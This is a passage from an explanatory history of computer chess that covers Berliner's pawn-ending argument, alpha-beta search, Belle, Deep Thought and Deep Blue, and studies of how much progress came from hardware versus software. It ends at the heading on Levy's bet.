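One of Berliner's arguments for plans was later tested directly. In his thesis he described a pawn ending, with White to move, that he thought no program could handle without a global strategy. Chess players name squares by column, a to h from White's left, and by row, 1 to 8 from White's side. The pawns are locked together except for White's pawn on f6, which is two steps from becoming a queen. Black's king must stay close enough to stop it. White can win by moving its king around the left end of the pawns, through a3, to attack Black's pawn on e6 from behind.

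Berliner predicted that, in one position, every program of 1974 would search five plies and play the king to e3. The program would find no gain of material within that depth, and its evaluation function would favour a king in the centre. On the next move the king would already be on the square the function rated best, so the program would have to move it back. Berliner thought even a poor human player would see that this achieved nothing. He wanted a program to check for immediate tactics first, then work out where the king would be most useful and look for a route there while ignoring Black's moves. He considered the ability to generate such goals "absolutely necessary".

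In May 1989 McCarthy was due to give a lecture in Edmonton, where the world computer championship was taking place. On the morning of the lecture, he asked some of the participants to try the position on their programs. McCarthy reports that all the programs solved it in three to twenty seconds. They used brute force with the help of transposition tables, which store results for positions already searched.

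The tables help so much here because hardly anything can move. While it guards against the pawn, Black's king has only eight squares: d7, d8, e8, f7, f8, g8, h7 and h8. Even if White's king could stand on any of the 64 squares, there would be only 512 arrangements, or 1,024 counting whose turn it is. But if each king had just four moves a turn, there would be about 275 billion sequences of 19 plies, which is how long it can take White to win the pawn. A program without tables would search the same few positions over and over. In an earlier draft of the lecture, McCarthy says that even Belle failed on a version of the problem when its tables weren't working.

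He was not satisfied with the programs' success, because a person can solve the problem with far less work:

1. White's king walks to c5 in five moves. Black cannot interfere without letting the f6 pawn become a queen.
2. The king then reaches d6 in at most three more moves, even if Black's king is on d7.
3. From d6 it captures the pawn on e6 in at most two moves, even if Black's king is defending it from f7.

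White therefore wins the pawn within ten moves. During the walk to c5, the player needs to know only that Black's king is on one of its eight squares, not which one. If White's king started on h3, the capture would take 14 moves, but a person would find the problem no harder.

McCarthy proposed "condensed move trees" to represent this kind of reasoning. In one version, a single branch stands for White's whole walk to c5 while Black's king stays on its eight squares. A side branch covers the case where Black's king leaves those squares and White answers by advancing the pawn. He also considered the objection that people use brute force too, through parallel processing in their brains that they don't notice. He allowed that parallel processing might help a player spot the idea of going around the pawns, but the plan itself doesn't need it. The same contrast appeared in full games. In notes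 written shortly before the lecture, McCarthy (1989) pointed out that Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, but with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used.

The test was informal, and McCarthy did not say which programs took part or how many positions they examined. Still, programs with no global goal found the win, which refutes Berliner on this position. McCarthy was comparing how much work people and programs did, so the result doesn't refute him. But he had supplied the plan himself. His condensed trees recorded such reasoning, and he had no program that could produce it.

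A plan also has to fit the position. Berliner noted that adding a white pawn on b4 and a black one on b5 turns the win into a draw. The extra pawns block the king's route, so a program that had memorised "go around the left" would follow a plan that no longer works.

Search did less well in some blocked endings. Marsland (1987), in *Searching for Chess*, wrote that tables had extended the reach of search in some endings with few available moves, but that other equally constrained endings remained unsolvable without planning. He later gave the example of a 1979 game between the programs Chaos and Duchess. After more than ten hours, Duchess had made 21 bishop moves in a row without progress, and the game ended by adjudication after White's 111th move. In 1991 Marsland doubted that many programs could do any better, and he thought search could teach researchers little there. Berliner had thought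 much the same about his own position in 1974.

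## How did search reach the world championship?

Shannon calculated that a machine examining every variation would need more than sixteen minutes to look six plies ahead, even at a million positions a second. By 1980 the chess machine Belle could examine only 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Yet it searched about eight plies ahead in ordinary middle-game positions within tournament time limits. Most of the difference came from alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as minimax while examining far fewer positions.

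### Pruning a small tree

In the earlier minimax example, White had three possible moves and Black had three replies to each. Minimax scores all nine final positions, while alpha-beta needs to score only five.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | Worth +1 |
| B | −7 | skipped | skipped | Worth −7 at most |
| C | −6 | skipped | skipped | Worth −6 at most |

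The program scores all three replies to A, and Black's best one leaves White with +1. It then scores the first reply to B at −7. Black can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −7 to White. White can already get +1 from A, so the program drops B without scoring the other two replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason.

Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the idea in terms of refutations. If a move leaves White's queen open to capture, the program needs to find only that capture to reject the move. But it has to check all of White's answers to the capture, in case one makes up for the lost queen. Hsu thinks human players have always reasoned this way without naming it.

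In a deeper tree, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best score White is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. If White can't get more than alpha from a position, White will avoid it. If White can get beta or more, Black will avoid it. In both cases, the program skips the rest of that branch.

The method has no single inventor. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a form of pruning in 1958, and Marsland notes that others trace the idea to McCarthy's group at MIT. The first thorough treatment appears to be a 1963 paper by the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno. Some early versions kept only one of the two numbers, so they searched some branches they could have skipped.

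The saving is largest when the program always looks at the best move first. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it needs one good move at each of White's turns, but every possible reply by Black. To prove that White can get no more, it needs every White move but only one good reply to each. With b legal moves a turn and d plies, the two proofs together need this many final positions:

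b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. The formula subtracts 1 because both proofs include the line in which both sides play their best moves. For the small tree above, it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With Ensmenger's average of 38 legal moves, the numbers are:

| Plies | Minimax | Alpha-beta, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,444 | 75 |
| 4 | 2,085,136 | 2,887 |
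| 6 | about 3.0 billion | 109,743 |
| 8 | about 4.3 trillion | about 4.2 million |

Marsland uses an average of 35 moves, which makes every figure smaller but doesn't change the contrast. In the best case, alpha-beta lets a program search about twice as deep for the same work. In that case, Shannon's imaginary machine, with thirty moves a turn, could have finished its six-ply search in about a twentieth of a second.

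### Putting the best move first

The best case depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it searched the small tree in the order C, B, A, and took Black's replies from right to left, it would have to score all nine positions. A program can't know the best move before searching, so programmers looked for ways to guess it with little computation.

Captures are a good first guess, because the best reply to a bad move is often to take something. Another good guess is a "killer move", one that has just refuted a different line at the same depth. Schaeffer's "history heuristic" later extended this idea to the whole tree. For each pair of starting and finishing squares, his program counted how often that move had worked well anywhere in the search, and it tried the most successful moves first. A wrong guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer, so these rules of thumb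 are much safer than the filters that ruined selective programs.

With iterative deepening, a program searches one ply, then starts again and searches two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. It always has a move ready, and each search gives it a better guess about which moves to try first in the next. The repetition adds little work. If every extra ply takes six times as much work, all the earlier searches together add no more than a fifth to the last one. Marsland measured an average overhead of about 5 percent, even without tables to carry results forward. With tables, early experimenters were surprised to find that the repeated searches often took less time than going straight to the final depth.

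The most useful of these are transposition tables, which had made Berliner's pawn ending solvable. They also help in ordinary positions, because different move orders often lead to the same position. Each entry records the best move found, the score, the search depth, and whether the score is exact or an upper or lower limit. If the earlier search was deep enough, the program can often reuse the score. If not, it can at least try the stored move first.

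The program needs to find the right entry quickly. In 1970, Albert Zobrist proposed what became by far the most popular method. It gives a random number to every combination of a piece and a square, 768 in all, and combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a single index using exclusive-or, an operation that cancels itself when repeated. After a move, the program can therefore remove the number for the piece's old square and add the one for its new square, without going over the rest of the board.

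Tables help most in blocked endings like Berliner's. In another blocked ending, Cray Blitz found the full winning line on its 33-ply search after examining about four million positions in 65 seconds.

Programs also saved work by checking only whether a move was worse than the best one so far, which takes less searching than finding out how much worse. Marsland's test program combined this idea with iterative deepening and several kinds of table, and came close to the best case at odd search depths.

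### Where to stop

When a program reaches its depth limit in the middle of an exchange, quiescence search continues from there. In its simplest form, it looks only at captures. The side to move can either capture or accept the evaluation function's score. After a capture, the other side gets the same choice. The search ends when a player accepts the score or has nothing left to capture.

Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search, which examines captures, played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four more plies can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, while quiescence search usually multiplies it by only two to four. A program typically spends at least half its time on these captures, so chess machines needed hardware that could generate them quickly.

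Quiescence search makes the horizon effect less severe but does not remove it. Marsland gives an example in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can't save the queen but can block the bishop with a pawn. The bishop takes the pawn, Black blocks with another, and after four pawns an eight-ply search has reached its limit with the queen still on the board. The program's score shows four lost pawns and a safe queen, although Black is about to lose the queen as well.

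Programmers made their programs search some lines more deeply than others. A reply to check often didn't count towards the depth limit, since there are only a few legal replies and they take little time to examine. In 1988, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Hsu extended this idea with "singular extensions". When one move is much better than all its alternatives, the program searches it more deeply, because the whole line depends on it.

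### From Northwestern to Belle

Slate and Atkin's Northwestern program combined many of these techniques. Marsland describes the wider move away from selective search as a clear separation between search, which became purely mechanical, and chess knowledge, which went into the evaluation function. This separation also made programs easier to improve, because a programmer could change how a program scored positions without changing which moves it considered.

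An early version of the program, Chess 4.0, was the North American champion in 1973 and finished second to Kaissa at the first world championship the next year. Chess 4.6 won the second world championship in 1977. By then the program was running on a Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of the time. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) report in *Deep Blue System Overview* that Chess 4.5 reached Class A, the level of a strong amateur, on this machine. On its usual computer, which was ten times slower, it played more than a full class lower (over 200 rating points).

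Slate and Atkin also found ways to evaluate each position faster. If one side had lost a queen in a line where the program expected material to be level, no pawn weakness could make up the difference, so Chess 4.5 skipped the rest of the evaluation. This saved a great deal of work because a program that tries every legal move looks at many terrible ones. Hsu estimates that in a typical 12-ply brute-force search, 60 to 90 percent of final positions are off balance by more than a pawn. He considers every later chess machine in some way a copy of Chess 4.5.

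Thompson and Condon put the whole scheme into hardware. They built their first custom machine in 1977. By 1980 Belle had special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, and it cost about $17,000. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Condon and Thompson (1988) describe its advantage as "speed". In the early 1980s Belle became the first computer to earn a US master rating, and its builders received the $5,000 Fredkin prize for this.

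### What another ply was worth

Thompson also used Belle to test how much search depth mattered, playing versions of the machine against each other that differed only in how many plies they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each version from three to seven plies played twenty games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The deeper version rated an average of 246 points higher. In the second, published with Condon in 1983, every version from four to nine plies played twenty games against every other, 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points per ply.

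These are large gains. A player with a 217-point lead has an expected score of about 78 percent. Since an extra ply takes about six times as much work, the figures imply a gain of nearly 100 points each time the machine's speed doubled. A team could now estimate how much stronger a faster machine would play.

Researchers who repeated the test with other programs got similar averages:

- Hitech gained 195 points a ply.
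- Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained 232.
- Schaeffer's program Phoenix gained 228.
- The Turk, another Alberta program, gained about 200.

In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) summarize the chess results as showing that a program scores roughly 80 percent against a copy of itself that searches one ply less. In Othello and checkers, by contrast, each extra ply brought a smaller benefit than the last.

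It was much harder to tell whether the gains in chess would also shrink. The Deep Blue team read Thompson's results as showing a serious slowdown beyond eight plies, while Heinz saw only a slight hint of one. Twenty games are too few to settle this. If one version scores 15 out of 20, Heinz's method gives a 95 percent range of about 56 to 94 percent for its true scoring rate, or a lead of 40 to nearly 480 rating points. Heinz estimated that researchers would need at least a thousand games per match.

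Heinz then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. It played 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less.

| Plies searched | Score of the deeper version | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 64.1% | 101 |
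| 12 against 11 | 61.9% | 84 |

The gains do shrink, and there are enough games to rule out chance. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games throughout, but it won less often and drew more often as the depth increased. Heinz tested only Fritz, though, which also searched some lines beyond the stated depth, as strong programs normally did.

Thompson's main finding therefore holds for the depths he tested, but his figure of 200-odd points per ply did not predict the gain at 12 plies well, at least for Fritz. Games between copies of one program may also exaggerate the benefit of deeper search against other opponents. The Deep Blue team says that later games against people and other machines confirmed the basic rate of improvement, but gives no figures.

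### Deep Thought

Cray Blitz and Hitech, the leading programs of the mid-1980s, followed Belle's example. Cray Blitz used a supercomputer, and Hitech had a custom chip for each of the 64 squares. At the 1986 world championship, Hitech failed to win from a better position against Cray Blitz, and the two finished in a four-way tie for first place. But two years earlier David Levy, an International Master about as strong as Cray Blitz, had won all four games of a match against it by steering for positions that computers handled badly.

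Hsu began building a new machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. He fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. One of his original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The first version, ChipTest, led to Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to perform at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive games. It won the world computer championship the following year, despite several programming errors.

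Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, Hitech were stronger than expected for their speed, based on Belle's results. Hsu and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest that Belle may have made poor use of extra speed, or that deep searches need different chess knowledge. They also note that by the late 1980s all the top programs had important selective parts, such as singular extensions.

The idea that deep searches need different knowledge might also explain why chess experts' repeated changes to Deep Thought's evaluation function had done little good. In his contribution to the 1991 panel report by Levinson and colleagues, Hsu says that the experts brought prejudices along with their expertise. A strong warning about isolated pawns may be necessary for a player who examines a few dozen positions, but it could make a machine too cautious, because a search of millions of positions may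 already show whether the pawn will be lost.

Hsu proposed leaving most of the weighting to statistics, and he called such a machine almost "knowledge-free". The statistics would also determine the form of each rule, such as whether the penalty for an isolated pawn should change as pieces leave the board. His evidence was one team's experience with one machine, and he gave no figures for how much worse the experts had made it. But his proposal addressed a real weakness of hand-set weights, since nobody can tell by looking at them whether they suit the search.

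In October 1989 Deep Thought played an exhibition match against Kasparov and lost easily. Hsu and Campbell, who had moved to IBM that year, used the rating curve to work out how much faster a machine would have to be. Kasparov was rated about 350 points higher, and they added another 200 because he had studied the computer's games. At nearly 200 points a ply, making up 550 points would take three more plies. Each ply takes six times as much work, so the machine would have to be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast as Deep Thought, searching about 150 million positions a second. The team said this calculation assumed that the gain per ply would stay the same.

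### Deep Blue

IBM first built an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, which examined 3 to 5 million positions a second and by 1995 was playing about 200 rating points below Kasparov. The team learned from it that more search wouldn't fill the gaps in long-range chess knowledge, so they would have to fill them deliberately. They also learned that the deeper a machine searched, the more selective it should be.

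Hsu spent more than three years designing a chip that could play chess by itself. The evaluation function, which scored king safety, pawn structure, trapped pieces, control of squares and many other features, took up two thirds of the chip. The circuits that controlled the search took up only about 5 percent. A fast part of the evaluation circuit gave a rough score. A slower part handled the more complicated features and ran only when the rough score wasn't decisive, which was in about 15 percent of positions at realistic search depths.

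Other knowledge came from outside the chip. The team built an opening book from a database of 300,000 games, keeping only moves that players had chosen often and with good results. For endings with five pieces or fewer, including the kings, the software could look up the result in a database. Thompson and others had made such databases by working backwards from won positions. Some of the results surprised chess players. For example, a king and two bishops generally beat a king and knight, although it can take 66 moves.

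The first version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, and after four games the score was level. Kasparov had identified its weaknesses by then, and he won the last two games easily to take the match 4–2. A year before the match, the team had thought a system with just eight of the new chips might be as strong as an unprepared Kasparov. Hsu concluded from the match that speed alone was not enough.

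For the rematch Hsu revised the chip and put chess knowledge ahead of speed. The team tried to include every idea it could from chess books, along with others that books leave out because human players don't need to be told them. Software could now change the weight of each positional feature separately, so the team could correct a weakness during the match without making a new chip. Hsu liked this arrangement because he only had to know whether a feature mattered and didn't have to play chess well himself.

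The 1997 machine combined 30 IBM processors with 480 chess chips, 16 for each processor. Hsu describes a 12-ply search as having three stages:

1. One processor searches the first four plies, which produces about a thousand times as many positions.
2. All 30 processors share these positions and search another four plies, which multiplies the number by about a thousand again.
3. The chess chips search the last four plies and then carry out the quiescence search.

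The ordinary processors examined less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth, so the machine could use complicated rules for extending the search without slowing down. The basic search reached about 12 plies, and forcing lines were searched up to about 40.

Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. All 480 together could in theory have examined about a billion a second, but they sustained 200 million because it is hard to keep so many chips busy. That speed was still somewhat above the target set after the 1989 match, and it allowed nearly 40 billion positions to be searched for each move. Minimax without pruning would have needed to search up to 40 billion times as many positions to reach the same depth.

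The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, and the next three were draws. The team adjusted the weights of positional features between games. On 11 May Kasparov resigned the sixth game, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

Deep Blue beat the world champion under normal tournament conditions, which was the goal its team had set. The win is poor evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because the match was level before the last game and the two never played again. The match also cannot show why Deep Blue did better than in 1996, because the team had changed the chips, the evaluation and the software together.

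### How far was it brute force?

Deep Blue's basic 12-ply search was largely brute force, but it reached 40 ply on some lines by searching selectively. A machine that tried every move could not have come close to 40 ply, even with perfect pruning.

Shannon's Type B ideas included searching further in unsettled positions and discarding unpromising moves. Deep Blue relied heavily on the first. Its basic search avoided the second, although its quiescence search ignored most quiet moves. The successful machines were selective mainly where mistakes did little harm. A program that extends the wrong line wastes time, but one that discards the right move may never find it.

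These extensions also required chess knowledge, since someone had to decide which moves counted as forcing. Ensmenger's claim that only the evaluation function requires real knowledge of the game is true of the simplest minimax program, but not of Deep Blue.

The designers' priorities don't fit the label "brute force" very well either. Hsu thought a new design on a more advanced manufacturing process could have made each chip more than ten times faster, but considered it too risky in the time available. More work on the software could have made the whole system two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend that effort on chess knowledge instead. Thompson had described the leading programs of 1990 as "intensive applications of technology and known techniques". That describes Deep Blue better than "brute force" does, though it leaves out how much chess knowledge the team had to put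 into the machine.

Compared with a person, however, Deep Blue relied overwhelmingly on search. It used its knowledge of chess to score positions and decide which lines to follow further, but it had nothing like Berliner's plan of walking the king around the pawns. The master in Shannon's example considered 44 positions before choosing a move, and Deep Blue examined nearly a billion positions for each of those 44.

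## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, more than a thousand times as many as Belle in 1980. Programmers also learned to use speed much better, so this increase alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster computers. Some researchers have compared ratings with hardware over several decades. Others have run programs at the speeds of another decade's computers, which better separates the effect of hardware from that of programming.

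### What a faster machine gains

Because each extra ply takes about six times as much work, the depth gained depends on the logarithm of the speed-up:

extra plies = log(speed-up) / log 6

| Speed-up | Extra plies | Rating gain at 200 points a ply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.4 | 77 |
| 6 times | 1 | 200 |
| 36 times | 2 | 400 |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 | 771 |
| 1,000,000 times | 7.7 | 1,542 |

The strength of chess programs grew roughly with the logarithm of their computers' speed, although people often say it grew in proportion to speed. Going from one million positions a second to two million adds about as much strength as going from 100 million to 200 million. The table overstates the gains from large speed-ups because it assumes that every ply is worth 200 points, while Heinz found that the gains shrink as the search gets deeper.

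The 6 in the formula depends on the software. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that 6 is about the best alpha-beta can do alone, and that later methods bring the figure below two. One of them, late move reductions, searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. Another, null-move pruning, lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the opponent is still losing badly even then, the program stops searching that line.

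If each extra ply only doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast searches ten plies deeper instead of four. The search is less thorough at these plies, and a program may take longer to notice a hidden checkmate. But late move reductions only postpone the full examination of a move, whereas the filters in the old selective programs discarded moves permanently. Better software therefore makes extra speed more valuable, so nobody can divide the progress neatly between hardware and software.

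### Fifty points a year

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades. She thought the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of this gain, but called the estimates very noisy.

In a book Grace used as a source, David Levy and Monty Newborn matched each ply gained through faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace pointed out that this would leave no room for software improvements in that period, which she found implausible. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

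The longest continuous record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other and publishes their ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using figures from Wikipedia that the researchers had not checked. The top rating rose at a nearly steady rate, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress.

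That jump had at least two causes. The association moved some programs to new computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At about the same time, Deep Rybka 3 took over first place. Grace also found jumps at about that time on two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware. The Swedish jump is roughly as large as the two effects combined.

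We can't tell from the straight line alone what caused it. If computers speed up by the same percentage every year, a logarithmic relation would produce a steady gain in points, but so would steady improvements in software. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the top Swedish rating passed the highest human rating in 2006, at 2902, and had reached 3558 by July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. The comparison with people is loose because games between computers don't tie their ratings to the human scale.

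Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware much more of the credit. In their data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and they attributed the other 12 percent to everything else, such as better algorithms.

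The 12 percent is not a fair estimate of software's contribution, because the calculation didn't measure software separately. Hardware and software both improved throughout the period, so a line fitted to hardware alone also includes most of the effect of better programs. Almost anything that rose steadily after 1957 would have fitted the ratings well. Thompson and colleagues also measured computing power in positions per second, which depends partly on the program. They argue that experiments have already proved that more computing improves performance, which is true of chess but doesn't show how much of the progress came from computing. They acknowledge in their conclusion that computing's contribution implicitly includes the algorithms needed to use it.

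Cost data suggest that the share of progress due to faster computers changed over time. Spending on hardware for the leading chess systems peaked around Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while ratings kept rising.

### Modern engines at 1990s speeds

A better test is to keep the program the same and change only the computer's speed. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC with a 486 processor. He also wrote that ratings rise with the square of computing power, but his own graph, which had a logarithmic scale, did not show this.

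A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the work with better speed measurements. An independent list rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 when it searched 17.5 million positions a move. Hippke played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then played that copy against another with half the copy's time, and so on through twelve halvings. The table shows every fourth result, so each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above.

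| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Programs at the bottom of the range lost nine times as many points from the same slowdown as those at the top, so a fixed number of points per doubling of speed is only a rough rule for the middle.

With the new measurements, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer from 1997, not 1994. The PC programs available at the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software could have saved roughly ten years of waiting for faster machines.

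The contrast with Deep Blue is even larger. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001), or about 23 billion positions in a three-minute move. Stockfish 8 needed between 68,000 and 137,000 positions a move for a similar rating, less than one hundred-thousandth as many. Deep Blue wasted some of its effort, since the team estimated that its parallel search was only 8 to 12 percent efficient. They had also left out null-move pruning because early research had not convinced them that it was worth building into the hardware.

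These comparisons are rough. Hippke played only 100 games in some of the matches at the top of the range, too few to measure a difference of 14 points. The speeds he assigned to years before about 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, and old machines had much less memory than Stockfish normally uses. Games between copies of one engine also tend to exaggerate differences in strength, which would make the slowed-down versions look too weak. Correcting for this would strengthen his conclusion.

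Nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1997 with better ideas alone, because its developers test changes by having the engine play thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computing. Some of the apparent gain from software therefore came from the hardware that programmers used to develop the engine.

### Old engines on modern machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for comparing old and new engines at both old and new computer speeds. He suspected that programmers had partly been adapting their engines to bigger computers. If so, a new engine's advantage might be modest at old speeds but enormous at new ones, because the old engine had never needed to use so much computing power.

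In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. This result shows that the gap was huge, but we can't use it to calculate the size of the gap or how much Rebel had gained from the faster machine.

Hippke got a usable result by comparing Stockfish 3, released in 2013, with Stockfish 13, released in 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster at running the engine over that period. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, and eight times as much raised its rating by 189 points. The difference between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress.

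This overstates the hardware share. The 379 and 631 points are differences between the programs at equal speed, so they leave out the benefit of faster computers. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives the full gain over the eight years, and hardware's share of that is 23 to 33 percent. Measuring in speed gives a similar answer. Better software was worth five doublings of speed and better hardware was worth three, which puts hardware's share at 38 percent.

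All these games lasted about 30 seconds or less, and part of the software gain came from a neural network the developers had added to Stockfish's evaluation. The result also covers a period long after Deep Blue, so it can't be applied to the decades before 1997. But it fits another test Regan describes, in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast.

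### Chess and the "bitter lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the machine-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument for computing power. He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers add their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but he thinks it later holds them back. Chess is his first example. He writes that "massive, deep search" defeated Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

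The Stockfish experiments do not contradict Sutton, because he was not comparing hardware with software. He recommends general methods that let a program get more out of a faster computer. Alpha-beta, transposition tables and null-move pruning are methods of this sort, clever ideas that contain almost no knowledge of chess. Hippke credits Sutton with the view that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less, but Sutton's essay has no such figure. The experiments do refute the cruder claim that chess programs improved almost entirely because computers got faster.

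Deep Blue is a harder case for Sutton, because its builders put so much chess knowledge into it. According to Campbell and colleagues, the evaluation function grew from around 6,400 features in 1996 to over 8,000 in 1997. The team spent the vast majority of its time between the two matches designing, testing and tuning it. One rule gave a rook blocked by a pawn of its own side about half the credit it would have had on an open file, if that pawn could clear the way by capturing an enemy pawn. The team considered this rule critically important in the second game of the rematch, which Deep Blue won.

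Michael Nielsen, who replied to Sutton as a self-described outsider, cites the rook rule as evidence that Deep Blue was a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. He also objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale. Even if general methods win in the end, a team that wants to win in five years may do better with a hybrid.

Nobody measured how much the chess knowledge added to Deep Blue between 1996 and 1997 was worth, and the machine also got faster. Its average speed rose from between 50 and 100 million positions a second to 126 million. At under 100 rating points per doubling, the extra speed was worth at most about 130 points. Regan estimated the quality of play by checking the moves with a later engine, and got ratings of 2915 for 1996 and 2850 for 1997. The margins of error were around 200 points, too large to tell whether either change helped.

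Sutton's description of the researchers fits AI researchers in general better than chess programmers. Most competitive chess programmers had given up on imitating human players by about 1980, so few can have been shocked in 1997 that search worked. His claim that human knowledge eventually holds a program back also fits the next two decades poorly. In 2016 people still chose the features in the strongest engines' evaluation functions, though by then programmers set the weights through massive testing. A fair test of the claim requires a program that works out its own evaluation, and no such program produced a decisive result in chess until 2017.

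"Search rather than insight" accurately describes how these programs choose a move. McCarthy complained that they were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). Fast hardware was also essential in 1997, since no program of the time could have played at Kasparov's level on a PC. But the phrase is wrong about the programmers, who needed a great deal of insight to decide which positions a machine could safely skip. Very little of that insight was about how people think, which is what Simon had hoped to learn from chess.

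## What did experts forecast about computer chess, and how did they do?

Chess taught Simon little about how people think, and a computer beat the world champion about thirty years later than he had forecast. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a speech Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. One of their four predictions for the next ten years was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

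They based their forecast mainly on the speed of research. In the extracts printed in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they describe their own program, which discovered proofs of mathematical theorems, but warn that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Their evidence from chess was weaker still, as they could report only that several computers could play rudimentary chess.

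Berliner, then a strong player who had not yet entered AI, had read the articles on the Newell, Shaw and Simon program. In a memoir quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says he laughed at the forecast because he saw nothing in the program that could take it even to master level. The program had never played a tournament game. When he raised the matter years later, Simon answered that such predictions were important because they galvanized a field towards its goals. That may be true, but in the speech Simon had presented the forecast as an estimate, not as a way to rally the field.

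### What chess players expected

Computer makers had been bolder than Simon. *Computer Chess Timeline* (Wall, 2020) reports that advertisements in 1948 claimed the UNIVAC computer played chess so perfectly that no person could beat it. *Chess and Computers*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, describes another case and gives the original sources. A designer claimed that his 500-pound computer played unbeatable chess, and the head of a rival company offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over twenty games. The computer's owners declined, saying that the machine was needed for the defence effort.

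Chess players disagreed about how well machines would play. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a person or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years scientists could build a machine able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said no machine could play chess better than a person, and compared the game to music. David Bronstein expected separate championships for people and machines. The same year, the American writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg thought people would probably keep the title for centuries, unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain".

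Averbakh expected computers to compete with grandmasters in about 1998. Deep Thought was doing so by 1988, so his date was ten years too late, though it was close to the date of Deep Blue's win.

### Levy's bet

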